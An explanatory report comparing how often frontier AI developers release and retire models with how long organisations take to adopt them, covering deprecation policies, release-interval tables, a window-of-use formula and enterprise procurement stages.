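# How Fast Frontier AI Models Are Replaced and How Fast Organisations Adopt Them

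## What is being compared, and why it matters for safety

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies develop these models and sell access to them, and now release new ones every few months. The organisations that buy access often need longer than that to choose a supplier, agree a contract, connect the model to their own data and software, and make it available to staff or customers. This difference in pace matters for safety because developers rely partly on real use to find faults that their own testing missed. If a developer replaces a model before many organisations have used it for serious work, some of its faults may never be found, or may be found only after the developer has turned its attention to a newer model.

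### One model from release to retirement

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* recommended the model for all uses and called it a "drop-in replacement" for the company's earlier models. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, ranks it second of 142 models at the time of release.

Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out 141 days later (a little over four and a half months), on 17 February 2026. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Default Model* (2026) confirms the date. Sonnet 4.5 was now superseded, meaning that a newer model existed in the same line, but Anthropic kept selling it for another nine months. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave developers notice on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail. Sonnet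 4.5 had lasted 14 months, and Epoch AI now ranks it 77th of 241.

Suppose a firm began buying Sonnet 4.5 on the day it was released and needed eight months to get a working system to its staff. The system would have gone live on 29 May 2026, 101 days after Sonnet 4.6 appeared. The firm could still have launched with Sonnet 4.5 and run it for six months. It could also have switched to Sonnet 4.6 before launch, in which case it would never have deployed the model it set out to buy.

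The eight months in this example cover the firm's first adoption of AI, meaning its purchase, integration and rollout. A firm already running an application on the older Sonnet 4 had the smaller job of a model swap, which replaces only the model inside the application.

### How organisations reach a model, and who decides when it changes

The simplest way to use a frontier model is through a chat subscription, where the developer decides which models are available. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.6 the default on its Free and Pro plans when it released the model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*). Subscribers can sometimes choose an older model from a menu until the developer removes it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu in February 2026 but kept it available to software developers (ypyl, 2026, *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026*).

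Those software developers use an application programming interface (API), a service to which a firm's own programs send requests. Each request names a model. A name that includes a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, refers to a snapshot, a fixed version whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) do not change. An application that names a snapshot has pinned it, and keeps using it until somebody edits the name or the AI developer retires the model. The customer therefore chooses when to switch, up to a deadline that the AI developer sets. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It leaves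 testing to customers, and advises them to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before they switch.

Buying the model through a cloud platform adds a third party. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock, its platform for AI models, on the day of release, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Customers of its separate cloud for US government work got the model six weeks later, on 10 November (AWS, 2025). Amazon also sets its own end dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 8 April 2027 for Sonnet 4.5, more than four months after Anthropic's own retirement date. During the last six months, new customers cannot start using the model, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, and the price may rise. Amazon does not automatically move customers to a newer model. For models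 launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days, depending on the model.

Google Cloud publishes its own retirement date for Sonnet 4.5, which matches Anthropic's. For standard deployments of OpenAI models, Microsoft's cloud lets customers choose in advance among three settings: move to each new default version as it arrives, move only when the current version retires, or never move automatically. With the third setting, the application stops working on the retirement date.

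Finally, when the model sits inside another vendor's software, that vendor usually decides when to replace it. In autumn 2025 Microsoft replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, and customers who had already opted in to Anthropic's models had to do nothing. The following spring Microsoft announced an automatic move to Sonnet 4.6, in a notice that the IT company itelio republished as *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had 30 days to test the newer model before the move and could postpone it once, for another 30 days. Microsoft warned them that answers might change in tone, formatting or quality. GitHub (2026) likewise set its own date for dropping Sonnet 4.5 from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

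For this one model, the end came at quite different times:

| Route | Who decides when the model changes | End of Sonnet 4.5 | Time since release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat service, Free and Pro plans | Anthropic | 17 February 2026 (no longer the default) | 4.6 months | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Microsoft, with one deferral | 30 May 2026 (30 June if deferred) | 8 months | itelio |
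| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | 1 September 2026 | 11 months | GitHub |
| Anthropic's API | The customer, up to Anthropic's deadline | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud | The customer, up to Google's deadline | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | Google Cloud |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer, up to Amazon's deadline | 8 April 2027 | 18 months | AWS |

Sonnet 4.5 disappeared soonest from the routes that deliver new models with the least effort. Other models show the same pattern. GitHub (2026) scheduled GPT-5 to leave Copilot on 17 February 2026, almost ten months before OpenAI's API shutdown date of 11 December. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from T-Systems, a German company that resells access to models, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as ending on 30 November 2026, although Anthropic has promised to keep the model until at least 30 June 2027.

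### The safety case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the fullest public argument that releasing models in succession helps safety. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to put each model into public use, learn from what happens, and make the next one safer. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses, but by February 2023 its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI argued that deploying less powerful systems first reduces the number of situations in which society has only one chance to get things right.

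The argument is roughly that testing before release cannot cover everything people will do with a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Public use reveals some of what the tests missed, and the developer turns those failures into new tests, training data and safeguards for the next model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) adds the assumption that AI improves in a continuous series of steps, so today's model is similar enough to the next one for developers to learn from it. If progress came in one sudden jump, experience with earlier systems would be worth much less, and extreme caution with each of them would make more sense. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post rewrote the company's safety history (Fortune, 2025).

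OpenAI restated the case in July 2026, after it had paused and then restored internal access to a model built for long tasks. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", it wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The episode is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence about public releases, because the users were inside the company, OpenAI was monitoring them, and it had time to repair the same model before restoring access.

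OpenAI's second reason for gradual release is that society needs time to adjust to AI. That benefit can build up over many models, even if each one lasts only briefly. Learning about a particular model's faults is more demanding and depends on five premises.

1. People use the model enough. A rare failure may need a very large number of requests before it happens even once.
2. They use it in the settings that matter. Millions of casual chats may reveal little about how a model behaves when it handles insurance claims or has access to a company's payment system.
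3. They use it for long enough. Some faults appear only in long tasks, or after people have come to depend on the system and check it less.
4. News of the failure gets back to the developer, with the right model's name attached.
5. The lesson applies to the next model.

The fourth premise is easiest to satisfy where the developer runs the service. OpenAI said in 2023 that offering models through its own products and API allowed it to monitor for misuse and respond. When the model is inside another company's product, a complaint may go to that company first, and the user may not know which model produced the answer. Microsoft said in its notice about Copilot Studio that, after the move to Sonnet 4.6, both historical and future analytics would refer to the new model by name. A customer who later looked back at an old failure could easily blame the wrong model.

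OpenAI is itself cautious about the fifth premise, and describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems". It has given one early example of a lesson that did carry over. OpenAI used reports from users who had flagged ChatGPT's answers as incorrect as a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy. The company said GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, although that figure does not separate the effect of the reports from other improvements between the two models.

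### The window of use

How much use a model gets, in which settings and for how long, depends partly on how much of its life is left when an organisation is ready for it. Let S be the release interval, the time between a model's release and that of its successor in the same line. Let A be the adoption time, from the start of buying to working use. For an organisation that starts on release day, the window of use is

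W = max(0, S − A)

The formula takes a maximum because a window cannot be negative. If A is eight months and S is three months, the organisation goes live five months after the successor came out, so W = 0. If A is three weeks and S is still three months, or about 13 weeks, W is about ten weeks. If an organisation starts late, that delay is also subtracted. With Sonnet 4.5, a US agency limited to Amazon's government cloud would have lost 42 of the 141 days before it could send a request.

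A superseded model can stay in use, so a second version of the formula replaces S with R, the time from release to retirement:

W = max(0, R − A)

R depends on the route. For Sonnet 4.5 and an adoption time of eight months, this window is about six months on Anthropic's API and about ten on Amazon Bedrock. In Copilot Studio, without the deferral, it is one day.

The version with R measures how long an organisation could run the model, and so how long its use could reveal a fault. The version with S measures how much of that use comes before the successor's release. This still overstates the time in which a fault could influence the successor's training, because developers have to finish training a model before releasing it. OpenAI, for example, spent more than six months on safety work between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. A fault that surfaces in the last weeks of a window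 may therefore come too late to affect the next model's training, though it can still lead to a new filter or a late correction.

A model can have a window of zero at one organisation and still be used elsewhere. Chat subscribers and customers of products like Copilot Studio may have it within days, and their use counts towards its exposure, the total amount of real use it receives. But that exposure does not include the experience of slow adopters. These probably include hospitals, banks and public agencies, where a failure could do serious harm.

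### Three meanings of "adoption"

Any estimate of A also depends on what "adoption" means. It can mean that an organisation uses AI at all, that it uses a certain vendor, or that it uses a particular model. Surveys usually measure the first, while vendors tend to publish the second. For example, Google Cloud reported that more than 4,000 customers had started using Anthropic's Claude models on its Vertex AI platform. That count does not show which Claude models they used or how heavily.

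Only the third meaning fits the window of use. Suppose a firm's staff first tried a chatbot in 2023, the firm signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025, and it put its first application into service on Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. A survey would count the firm as an adopter from 2023, and Anthropic would count it as a customer from 2025, even though it never adopted Sonnet 4.5.

Some usage figures for particular models exist. Anthropic's customers can export their own API usage by model, and when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said the model accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic. Estimating exposure from that share also requires knowing total traffic, because 0.1% of the traffic on a very large service can be more than a smaller product's entire usage.

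## How often new models appear and how long they stay available

How long a customer can use a model depends on when its successor arrives and when the developer withdraws it. Developers publish both dates, but the gap between releases varies widely depending on which releases one counts.

### Which releases count

Each developer sells several models at once. Anthropic's Claude models are Haiku (small), Sonnet (mid-priced), Opus (larger) and, since June 2026, Fable, the most capable model it sells to the general public. For years Google split its Gemini models into Pro and the cheaper Flash, but it named the fourth generation after chemical elements. OpenAI numbers its GPT models and now adds a second name, such as Astra for the most capable GPT-6 model and Sol for a cheaper one.

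A model's successor is the next one in the same line, so a reasonable rule is to count every new name or number within a line, from the first day the public could use it, previews included. New snapshots under an old name do not count, and neither do models built for one purpose, such as coding or speech. OpenAI's o-series, a set of reasoning models that it sold alongside GPT, is also left out. Under this rule the main releases were:

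| Line | 2022–2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 3.5 (30 Nov 2022), 4 (14 Mar), 4 Turbo (6 Nov) | 4o (13 May) | 4.5 (27 Feb), 4.1 (14 Apr), 5 (7 Aug), 5.1 (12 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec) | 5.4 (5 Mar), 5.5 (23 Apr), 5.6 (9 Jul), 6 (3 Sep), 6.1 (29 Sep), 6.2 (17 Nov) |
| Claude 1 to 2.1, then Sonnet | 1 (14 Mar), 2 (11 Jul), 2.1 (21 Nov) | 3 (4 Mar), 3.5 (20 Jun) | 3.7 (24 Feb), 4 (22 May), 4.5 (29 Sep) | 4.6 (17 Feb), 5 (30 Jun), 5.5 (28 Sep) |
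| Claude Opus | – | 3 (4 Mar) | 4 (22 May), 4.1 (5 Aug), 4.5 (24 Nov) | 4.6 (5 Feb), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) |
| Claude Fable | – | – | – | 5 (9 Jun), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) |
| Gemini Pro, then Argon and Carbon | 1.0 (13 Dec) | 1.5 (9 Apr) | 2.0 (5 Feb), 2.5 (25 Mar), 3 (18 Nov) | 3.1 (19 Feb), 4 Argon (13 Oct), 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |
| Gemini Flash, then Hydrogen | – | 1.5 (10 May), 2.0 (11 Dec) | 2.5 (17 Apr), 3 (17 Dec) | 3.5 (19 May), 3.6 (21 Jul), 3.7 (13 Aug), 3.8 (2 Sep), 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov) |

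Most of the OpenAI dates are in OpenAI's *Changelog* and on endoflife.date, a community-edited site that records when software loses support. The two sometimes differ by a day. Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes* give the dates for Claude models since October 2025. The date in a Claude model's name can be earlier than its launch date. Opus 4.5's name ends in 20251101, but Anthropic launched it on 24 November. The Gemini dates come from Google's release notes and, for the last few weeks, from a copy of them on the aggregator Releasebot, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

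The figures below are median release intervals in days, with the number of intervals in brackets. Each interval is counted in the year the successor model appeared.

| Line | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 171 (2) | 189 (1) | 97 (5) | 53 (6) |
| Claude 1 to 2.1, then Sonnet | 126 (2) | 106 (2) | 130 (3) | 133 (3) |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 111 (3) | 60 (5) |
| Claude Fable | – | – | – | 77 (2) |
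| Gemini Pro, then Argon and Carbon | – | 118 (1) | 238 (3) | 93 (3) |
| Gemini Flash, then Hydrogen | – | 215 (1) | 186 (2) | 63 (5) |

These samples are small, and one late model can move a median by weeks, but the two main Claude lines clearly differ. A new Opus model now comes out about every two months, while the wait for a new Sonnet model is a little over four months, about as long as the wait for a new Claude model in 2023.

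Most of these steps are point releases, such as Opus 4.7 after 4.6. Leaving out the steps that ended in a new whole number changes the 2026 medians only slightly, to 49 days for GPT and 65 for Opus. Whole numbers themselves arrive much more slowly:

| Developer | Days between major generations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to 5: 877; 5 to 6: 392 | 635 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 to 2: 119; 2 to 3: 237; 3 to 4: 444; 4 to 5: 383 | 310 |
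| Google | Gemini 1 to 2: 364; 2 to 3: 342; 3 to 4: 329 | 342 |

The median of all nine is 364 days, so "a new model every two months" and "a new model every year" are both fair descriptions of the same companies. Version numbers are a marketing decision and a poor guide to how much changed. An organisation has to test a point release before switching to it, just as it would a major one.

The rule for GPT also obscures differences between versions, because GPT-6.1 came out only in the cheaper ones. A customer who chose GPT-6 Astra on release day waited 75 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, while one who chose GPT-6 Sol on 22 September had a successor a week later.

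Counting new model names misses updates made under an existing name. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, follows whatever model ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI updated it four times between late May and early October 2026. An application that uses this name gets a new model each time without any change to its code.

### Why the industry looks faster than any one supplier

Headlines usually report figures for the whole industry. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted leading text and reasoning models from seven developers and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report based on a public release tracker, covers ten developers and lists 21 releases in 2023 and 84 in 2025. Segreto's count for 2025 is only 24, mainly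 because it includes only flagship models and treats a family launched on one day as a single release.

Both figures pool developers, which shortens the gap even if nobody speeds up. Release rates add together. If one company releases a model every 29 days and another every 35, which are Segreto's averages for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, the two together release one about every 16 days:

1 / (1/29 + 1/35) ≈ 16

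Including five more companies shortens the gap again. Segreto himself calls much of the industry-wide acceleration a "composition effect" of more developers entering the field.

New models arrive less often for a customer that relies on one developer than across the industry. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes launches by SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI between 8 and 16 July 2026. For a firm that had built its systems on GPT, only OpenAI's launch brought a successor. It came 77 days after GPT-5.5, and the next successor followed 56 days later.

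If every Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable model counts as an Anthropic release, the median gap between releases in 2026 is about 23 days. Yet no Claude line had a median below 60 days. Segreto's average of 29 days accurately measures how often Anthropic releases models, but it underestimates how long a customer's chosen model stays the newest in its line.

The pooled figure does matter to some buyers, such as a firm that uses an AI gateway, a service that routes each request to one of several providers' models. Such a firm can switch whenever any developer takes the lead. Even for this firm, most launches have little effect on which model leads. Keenable tracked the models that took first place on one benchmark index and averaged the gaps between the last five record-holders. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Many of those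 records went to a company that already held the lead or had just lost it. According to an undated page by Globaia, the lead on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has passed from one developer to another only 12 times since March 2023.

### Whether releases are speeding up

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argued that releases were speeding up only at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, published the same month, tested his claim by charting each developer's major releases since the start of 2023, and supported it. By its count, Anthropic had made 13 of these releases by mid-2026, OpenAI 11, Google 8, Meta 7 and DeepSeek 5.

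Segreto's figures show a similar trend. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years. Google's widened in 2026. His account of Meta is less reliable. He writes that the company had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Artificial Analysis describes Meta's July launch of Muse Spark 1.1, which came at least six days before his count ends.

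The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found no acceleration. In his data, the number of models that major developers released each month had been flat since November 2025, and large improvements in the best available score came about three and a half months apart. This conflicts less with the other two analyses than it seems. His sample starts after most of the 2025 speed-up, and it combines developers, so a speed-up at Anthropic and a slowdown at Google can cancel out.

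The claim about Google no longer holds. Google released two Pro or Flash models in the first half of 2026. Between 21 July and 18 November it released seven models at that level or above: three Flash models and four members of the Gemini 4 family. On current evidence, the three largest American developers are all releasing models more often than they did in 2024. The increase is clearest at OpenAI and in Claude Opus, while Claude Sonnet releases have not become more frequent.

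A rise in the number of releases is poor evidence of faster progress. If a developer releases a year's improvements in four models instead of one, the count quadruples, but the models are no better at the end of the year. Segreto thinks part of the recent speed-up in releases came from such a switch, which a developer can make only once. More frequent releases can also distort measurements of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that a higher cadence "mechanically looks like faster progress" in some ways of preparing the data. Epoch therefore repeated its analysis with scores interpolated for each day between record-setting models, so that a burst of launches would not count for more than a single one. It still found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, so capabilities have probably sped up.

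### How long a model stays available

A model usually stays available for months after its successor comes out. The next table lists every model in the release table that has come out since January 2025 and has a withdrawal date. "Withdrawn" means requests to the model fail or go to a different model. Dates after 5 December 2026 are scheduled.

| Model | Released | Successor, and days until it appeared | Notice given | Withdrawn | Days of notice | Days available |
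|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.1, 46 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 91 | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | GPT-5, 115 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 640 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5.1, 97 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2, 29 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 | 505 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 Feb 2025 | Sonnet 4, 87 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 | 360 |
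| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, 130 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Opus 4.1, 75 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | Opus 4.5, 111 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Sonnet 4.6, 141 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Opus 4.6, 73 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 424 |
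| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 5 Feb 2025 | 2.5 Pro, 48 | 4 Nov 2025 | 9 Dec 2025 | 35 | 307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 3 Pro, 238 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 | 616 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 Apr 2025 | 3 Flash, 244 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 | 593 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 3.1 Pro, 93 | 26 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 3.6 Flash, 63 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 | 142 |
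| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 3.8 Flash, 20 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 4 Carbon, 28 | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 | 63 |

The median model here was available for 389 days, about 13 months, and its customers had 61 days' notice of its withdrawal. These figures exclude models without a withdrawal date, which lowers the median availability. GPT-5.2, for example, is almost a year old, and OpenAI has not yet announced a withdrawal date.

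The three developers retire models quite differently. Anthropic has said that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release, and its recent retirements have followed a very regular pattern. It now gives an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually exactly one year after launch. However, its notice periods have become shorter. In autumn 2024 Anthropic set the minimum notice at six months. It gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3, but only 76 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose retirement it announced in August 2025. The minimum is now 60 days, and the notice for every retirement announced since April 2026 has been within two days of that minimum.

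OpenAI's models stay available for longer, though not for as long as they used to. GPT-4 was available for 1,319 days, or three years and seven months, while GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months. OpenAI gave the promised six months' notice for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down along with the remaining versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's retirement list does not include a reason for the shorter notice.

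A model's recommended replacement can change during a six-month notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By November, while GPT-5 was still running, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Sol.

Google's practice has changed most. In December 2025 it listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model remained available until December 2026. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users, but assured them that the models were not deprecated and would continue "until further notice". Forty-five days later it gave four weeks' notice that it would shut down 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Some newer models have been available for far less time. Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days, on the same day that its release notes announced the withdrawal,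 and Argon will have been available for nine weeks when it is withdrawn.

When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail until somebody fixes the application. Google now usually sends the request to a newer model instead and charges that model's price. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash since 8 October. This avoids an outage, but the name in the code no longer guarantees which model is in use, and a team that does not read the release notes could miss the switch. The replacement may also behave differently. Google warns Argon customers that Carbon can spend longer reasoning on complex tasks, which may raise their costs and slow down responses.

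The developers' main reason for withdrawing old models is limited computing capacity. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases, and Google gave a similar reason for restricting Gemini 2.5. Release and retirement dates are therefore linked, because the more often a company releases models, the more old ones compete for the same hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that one drawback of retirement is that researchers lose access to models for continuing and comparative studies. This is a serious loss for safety work, since an outside researcher who suspects a fault in a retired model may be unable to reproduce it.

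### Earlier and later endings

These withdrawal dates apply to the developers' own APIs. Chat services can drop a model much sooner. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the Claude app and from Claude Code, its programming tool, on 16 January 2026. Opus 4 had another five months on the API and Opus 4.1 almost seven.

Cloud platforms sometimes set their own retirement dates. Google Cloud announces a stable Gemini model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new users one month before that date. It retired each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after its release, the second on 24 September 2025. Google's separate Gemini API shut down the Gemini 1.5 models five days later, so a buyer cannot assume that a cloud platform will keep a model available for longer.

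Some customers can keep using a model after its official retirement. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who want continued access. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying Claude subscribers and, on request, to API users. It has not committed to doing the same for other models.

A model can also become unavailable before its replacement launches. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and began restoring it on 1 July. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Fable 5 was the newest model in its line for 84 days, and customers could use it for about 65 of them.

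### The two limits on the window of use

For the 17 withdrawn models, the spans from release to successor (S) and from release to withdrawal (R) were:

| Developer | Median S, in days | Median R, in days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (4 models) | 72 | 498 |
| Anthropic (6) | 99 | 389 |
| Google (7) | 63 | 142 |
| All (17) | 87 | 389 |

At the overall medians, an organisation that starts work on release day and needs 60 days to go live gets 27 days of use before the successor appears and 329 before withdrawal. If it needs 120 days, the successor appears before it goes live, but it still has 269 days, or almost nine months, before withdrawal. Most of the time in which a slower organisation could discover a fault therefore falls after the model has been superseded. How much of that time it uses depends on how quickly it moves to the newer model.

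Google's median covers models with very different lifespans. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash each lasted more than 19 months, but the four models in the table that Google released from November 2025 onwards all lasted less than five. An organisation that chose any of these four on release day and took five months to go live would have had to launch on a different model. Not every recent Gemini model is retired so quickly, and 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, is still available.

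## How long organisations take to buy and roll out an AI system

At the medians given above, an organisation that starts buying on release day has about three months to go live before its chosen model is superseded, and just under 13 months before that model is no longer available. Most first adoptions probably go live after the model has been superseded. Whether they go live while it is still available depends largely on how long integration takes, which is hard to predict.

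### From budget approval to staff rollout

Adopting an AI system for the first time involves roughly eight stages: budget approval, choice of vendor, security and legal review, contract, pilot, integration, production and rollout to staff. The order varies, and some firms run a pilot before signing a contract.

Three sources of uneven quality give durations. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,235 managers and executives and on 15 interviews. *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, from Madrona, an investment firm that backs AI start-ups, reports a 2026 survey of 150 senior buyers. State of AI's *Sandbox to Production*, an April 2026 web page by the consultant Brandon Sneider, gives a figure for almost every stage, but most are estimates without a stated source.

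| Stage | Published duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | No figure in these sources | – |
| First meeting with a vendor to signed contract | Under 6 months in 52% of deals | Madrona, survey |
| Security questionnaire | 4 to 8 weeks | State of AI, estimate |
| Data-protection assessment | 2 to 6 weeks | State of AI, estimate |
| Data-processing agreement | 4 to 8 weeks | State of AI, estimate |
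| Pilot | "A few months" | Deloitte, general description |
| Pilot, until it meets its goals | 3 to 6 months | State of AI, estimate |
| Integration and launch | Plans of 3 months can stretch to 18 | Deloitte, general description |
| Monitoring tools | 2 to 4 weeks | State of AI, estimate |
| Stable running before wider use | 90 days or more | State of AI, citing a survey |
| Staff training | 2 to 4 weeks | State of AI, estimate |

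At many firms the security and data-protection steps happen before the contract, so the rows overlap and do not simply add up.

A lack of money rarely seems to delay a project at the start. In Madrona's survey, 74% of buyers planned to increase their AI budgets over the next 12 months, and nearly half had a separate budget line for AI. Financial scrutiny comes later, when someone has to justify making a pilot permanent.

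In the same survey, 41% of enterprises mainly find AI tools through their own technical staff, so the choice of vendor often begins with a tool that an employee has already tried. Among Deloitte's respondents, 77% consider an AI product's country of origin and 58% build mainly with local vendors, so a multinational may need different suppliers in different markets.

Security and legal review is mostly waiting. State of AI estimates that a vendor needs 20 to 40 hours to answer a security questionnaire, yet the step takes one to two months. The reviews also happen in sequence, with lawyers waiting for the security team and the AI oversight committee waiting for the lawyers. If that committee meets once a month, submitting papers two days late can delay the review by four weeks.

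The buyer and vendor have to agree in the contract which other companies may handle the buyer's data, when the vendor must delete it, and whether anyone may train models on it. Price may also need more negotiation than usual. Madrona's buyers would most like to pay for results, but vendors offer them that kind of pricing least often.

Deloitte explains that pilots are comparatively quick because a small team can run one on cleaned-up data, separate from the company's other systems. They drag on when nobody has decided what would count as success. A healthcare AI leader told Deloitte that teams often can't say how they would scale up a successful pilot.

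Integrating an AI system with a company's other systems exposes it to problems the pilot was shielded from. An assistant that answers questions from company files must not show one employee another's salary, so it needs the same access rules as the files. If those rules are out of date or differ between systems, someone has to fix them first. Madrona's buyers ranked difficulty of integration as the top reason pilots fail to reach production, followed by security, privacy and compliance requirements, and then return on investment, with "didn't work as promised" in sixth place.

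Unusual cases that did not arise in the pilot appear in production, and Deloitte warns that a model with high accuracy in testing may not handle them correctly. An organisation is most likely to find such faults at this stage, so a late launch matters for safety as well as cost.

Getting staff to use an AI system can take longer than any other stage. Deloitte's respondents reported that the share of workers with approved AI tools rose from under 40% to around 60% in a year. Fewer than 60% of those workers used the tools daily, so daily users made up no more than about 36% of the workforce. Respondents named a lack of skills as the biggest barrier to bringing AI into existing work.

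### The eight-month figure

Many people say it takes eight months to go from prototype to production. State of AI traces that number to a July 2024 press release by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. The number is older than every model in the table of withdrawals above.

Sneider argues that newer data confirm it, but he adds figures from two different groups of projects. He cites a survey of 650 technology executives that the consultancy Digital Applied ran in February and March 2026. Stalled pilots had run for 4.7 months on average, and successful deployments had needed at least 90 days of stable running before they expanded. His total of about eight months is therefore not the duration of either kind of project.

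Sneider's own estimates for the separate stages imply a longer time. He describes the steps as sequential, and those in the table add up to nine to 16 months, not counting any wait for the two committees that must also approve the project.

Even a carefully measured average would be too low if it covered only finished projects. Suppose ten projects start on the same day. Eighteen months later, five have gone live, after 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months, and the other five are still in progress. The finished projects took eight months on average, but the average for all ten must be at least 13 months, because each unfinished project has already taken 18.

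Abandoned projects create a similar problem, because the eight-month figure covers only projects that reached production. By Gartner's figures, only 48% of AI projects did, which would mean the median project never reached production.

The distortion grows when firms are starting more projects over time, as they are with AI. A project that began six months ago can appear among the finished ones only if it took less than six months. Statisticians correct for this by including unfinished projects and calculating, for each month after a project starts, what share of those still in progress went live. That requires a start date for every project, which one-off surveys rarely collect. Madrona's 52% has the same weakness because it covers only deals that closed, leaving out negotiations that were ongoing or had collapsed.

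### Whether firms deployed as fast as they expected

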